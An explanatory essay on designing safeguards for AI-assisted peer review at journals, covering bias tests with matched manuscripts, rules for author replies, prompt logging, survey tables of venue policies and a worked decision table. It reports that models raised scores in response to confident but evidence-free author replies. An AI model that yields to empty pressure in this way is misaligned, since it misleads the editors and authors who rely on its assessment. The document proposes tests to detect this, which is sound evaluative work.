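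Checklists also change what authors write. *Treating AI review like the contentious policy design problem it is* (2026) warns that when useful habits become universal requirements, authors concentrate on displaying rigor and neglect work that isn't rewarded, such as better theory or exploratory research. Turner describes a proposal by King and Worthington that would make this easier to detect. A journal would publish its official review prompt, and authors would submit the resulting AI review with a letter explaining any disagreements. The editor would get a second AI review from a private prompt. If papers that do well on the public prompt often do badly on the private one, authors are probably tailoring their papers to the public prompt.

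### Changing what the model is asked to do

If a model must quote a passage for every criticism, invented criticisms are more likely to be caught. Software can confirm that the words are in the paper, and an editor can judge whether they support the criticism. But the selection of criticisms can still be unfair. All four complaints in the earlier homework example could have come with accurate quotations. The rule also makes omissions harder to report, since no passage shows that a control group is missing. For omissions, the model could list the sections it searched.

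Long lists of concerns make it easier for a reviewer who dislikes a finding to use them selectively. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5's reviews contained a median of 36 separate concerns, compared with 11 in human reviews. A journal could ask for the five most serious concerns in order, then check on matched manuscripts whether the same concerns appear regardless of the direction of the result.

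Another approach is to ask reviewers how they would have judged the same methods if the result had been the opposite. This draws on research such as *Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984), which reports two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test impressions of someone's personality. In both, getting people to consider the opposite reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is a reason for tool builders not to rely on a line in the prompt that asks the model to be impartial.

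The method has worked on some professionals. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that experts moved less toward a suggested value if they first listed arguments against it. But *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such techniques, draws mostly on laboratory studies of students, plus a few studies of managers and police officers. None of this research involved manuscripts.

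The effects can also be small. In *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, participants who saw a high score for a supplier's past performance rated its cost at 6.21 on average, while those who also considered the opposite rated it at 5.75. The stated chance of using the supplier again fell from 73.5% to 68.2%, and service ratings didn't change significantly. The significant results seem to depend on one-sided tests. With the more usual two-sided test, the *p*-value for the cost rating would be about 0.053.

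Reviewers who are asked whether a paper's result influenced them may sincerely answer that it didn't. It would be better to give them a specific task, such as listing what they would have praised in the methods if the finding had gone the other way. Specific tasks can also help models. Jhaveri and colleagues found that telling models to look for counterexamples improved their performance on number puzzles, mainly in thinking mode. Testers can include such an instruction in half the runs of the matched-manuscript test and see whether the gap between matched manuscripts narrows.

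Asking the model for the strongest case both for and against publication prevents a reviewer from requesting only criticism. But a model that has to argue against a sound paper may wrongly dismiss it, as happened when Balani and Panda asked for harsh criticism. Two cases of equal length can also make the arguments look evenly balanced when one side is much stronger. The model should therefore list points for the reviewer to check, without giving a verdict. If the safeguard works, the case against publication should include the planted error as often when the result is welcome as when it isn't.

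### When the author replies

Wang and colleagues got score increases from confident but empty replies. A rule that lets the model change a score only if it identifies new evidence, a passage it had missed, or a specific mistake in its own reasoning could limit these increases. The rule should include the last two because an author can be right without producing new data.

A person should check that the evidence cited in a reply answers the criticism. In the *ReviewerToo* simulation, replies that had to cite sources still shifted the model's assessment in favor of many papers that the conference had rejected. Wang and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, recording how the score changes after each exchange and sending the case to a human if the score drifts too far from the original assessment.

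To test the rule, a journal could give the model different replies to the same valid criticism. As a control, the model would score the paper again without any reply.

| Author's reply | Score compared with the control |
|---|---|
| Confident, but gives no evidence | Same |
| Cites real data that don't answer the criticism | Same |
| Provides data that answer the criticism | Higher |

A fourth reply points to a relevant passage in the paper. It needs to be used with a criticism that the paper already answers, and the score should then rise. A model that never changes its score would pass half of this test but still be a poor reviewer, because it would not raise its score when the authors were right.

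### Limits on tasks, and records of what happened

UC Davis' *Fighting Fire with Fire* recommends limiting AI reviews to tasks that the journal can validate, and running pilots that also measure how the system treats novel or risky work. For example, a journal can validate the AI's check of whether the numbers in a table add up, but not its judgment of whether a finding is important, because there is no answer key for importance. Limiting the AI's tasks this way is sensible, but it mostly shifts the bias to human reviewers, who can still call an unwelcome finding unimportant. A journal should therefore measure bias in the judgments it leaves to people as well as in the model's output.

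Using several models can prevent one model's leaning from affecting a whole committee. In the earlier example of four reviewers, the gap created by the shared model would disappear if two of them used a model that leaned equally far the other way. If the second model leaned the same way, perhaps because both were trained on the same literature, paying for it would not help. Testing each model separately shows whether their leanings differ.

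Disclosure takes little effort, but an editor learns little from "I used AI." It is more useful to know what the reviewer gave the model and whether that included an opinion of the paper. Logs of the prompts are more reliable than memory, and a journal that runs its own tool can keep them automatically. The prompts also contain reviewers' candid remarks, so the journal should tell reviewers about the logs and restrict who can read them. Some reviewers may switch to a private chatbot to avoid being recorded, as some ICML reviewers used models despite the ban.

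Logs can show how often reviewers state a verdict before asking the model for an assessment. If they do this less often after a change to the tool, but criticisms of papers with unwelcome findings don't become more accurate, the change has altered the prompts without helping the authors.

An editor can learn more from where the reviewer and an independent model disagree than from where they agree. The software could show the editor the reviewer's provisional judgment beside the model's first assessment. Comparing overall scores would produce too many false alarms with a model that scores generously, such as GPT-5. It is better to compare claims about specific points, such as whether the analysis accounts for pupils being in the same class. A specialist who doesn't know who made each claim could then check a sample of the disputed ones to see if the display helps. If editors side with the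 model as often when it is wrong as when it is right, the display isn't helping.

All these measurements apply to one version of one model with one prompt. A supplier's update can change the results, so the journal should fix the version where it can and repeat the test whenever the model or prompt changes. It should also keep its test manuscripts unpublished so that later models can't learn them in training.

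### What venues and publishers allow

Fichtl and colleagues collected the policies of leading AI conferences and medical journals in May 2026.

| Policy on reviewers' use of AI | AI conferences (63) | Medical journals (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 13 | 28 |
| Some uses allowed | 32 | 18 |
| No policy | 17 | 1 |
| Venue uses AI in its own review process | 1 | 1 |

Conferences that allow some use of AI mainly permit it for help with language. Of the 18 medical journals that allow some use, 15 prohibit uploading the manuscript. *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review* (Hoch, 2025) reports that the publishers PLOS and Wiley similarly let reviewers use generative AI to translate or edit their own comments, while *Science* forbids reviewers to use it at all.

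Hoch, who heads publication ethics at PLOS, explains that the restrictions guard against breaches of confidentiality, less rigorous assessment, misrepresentation of who wrote a review, and organized manipulation. Hoch doesn't list deference. Fichtl and colleagues recorded whether policies addressed help with grammar or readability, bans on uploading manuscripts or reviews, and mandatory disclosure, but not deference, so their survey can't rule out that some venue has a rule about it. Among the policies already described, the closest to such a rule is ICML's ban on handing over judgment, which doesn't cover a reviewer who forms a judgment first and then asks for help defending it.

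A reviewer who follows the confidentiality rules may give the model an opinion of the paper but not the paper itself, so the model can't check the opinion against the paper. This does little harm if the model only corrects grammar, but it matters more if "editing" includes making an objection sound stronger. Hoch points out that a journal can run its own tools where confidential text stays protected. A journal could give such a tool the manuscript without the reviewer's opinion.

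### A worked choice for one journal

Suppose a psychology journal receives 400 submissions a year and its publisher can run a model securely. The editor-in-chief proposes the following rules, and the editorial board sets their thresholds before any testing.

| Use | Decision | What would stop it or change the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every manuscript for listed errors in numbers and analysis | Allow | The test can't rule out a 10-point gap in detection between matched versions, or the model finds fewer than half the planted errors |
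| Assessing methods from a copy without results, which the reviewer opens after recording a score | Allow for one year | The copies reveal results, or the gap between welcome and unwelcome papers grows from provisional to final scores |
| Correcting the language of a finished review | Allow | More than 2 of 100 sampled reviews gain a new or stronger criticism |
| Writing a review from notes or a verdict | Refuse | The board would reconsider if a test ruled out 10 points of deference to the reviewer |
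| Changing scores after an author's reply | Refuse | The board would reconsider if the model passed every part of the reply test |

The error check comes first because the model will see the results. The publisher's journals share 300 pairs of matched manuscripts. Since no reviewer's opinion is involved, the model needs to review only the two versions of each paper, twice each. That makes 1,200 reviews, which would cost about $70 at the prices Leysen and colleagues paid.

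The model finds 58% of the errors in versions that support the prevailing view and 61% in versions that contradict it. If the difference has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points across papers, the 95% interval for the 3-point gap runs from about −1.5 to 7.5. The whole interval is within 10 points of zero, so the model passes. A statistically insignificant gap wouldn't have been enough to pass, because a small test can miss a large bias. An unbiased model would fail this rule about 27% of the time with 150 pairs and about 2% of the time with 300.

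In the autumn the supplier replaces the model, and the journal repeats the test. The new version finds more errors overall, but the gap is 7 points, with an interval from 2.5 to 11.5, so under the rule the journal must stop using the check. Because the editor might be tempted to make an exception, the board chose the threshold beforehand, and a statistics editor who had no part in buying the tool runs the test.

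The journal can reasonably keep some of the benefit by giving the new model a copy without results and asking it to check only the design and planned analysis, so the direction of the finding can't affect its search. This loses the checks that need the results, such as whether the numbers in a table agree with the text, but ordinary software can do some of those. The statistics editor can approve this narrower use after confirming that the copies don't reveal the results, but only the board can restore the full check. The handling editor still makes the decision on each paper and answers to the author for it.
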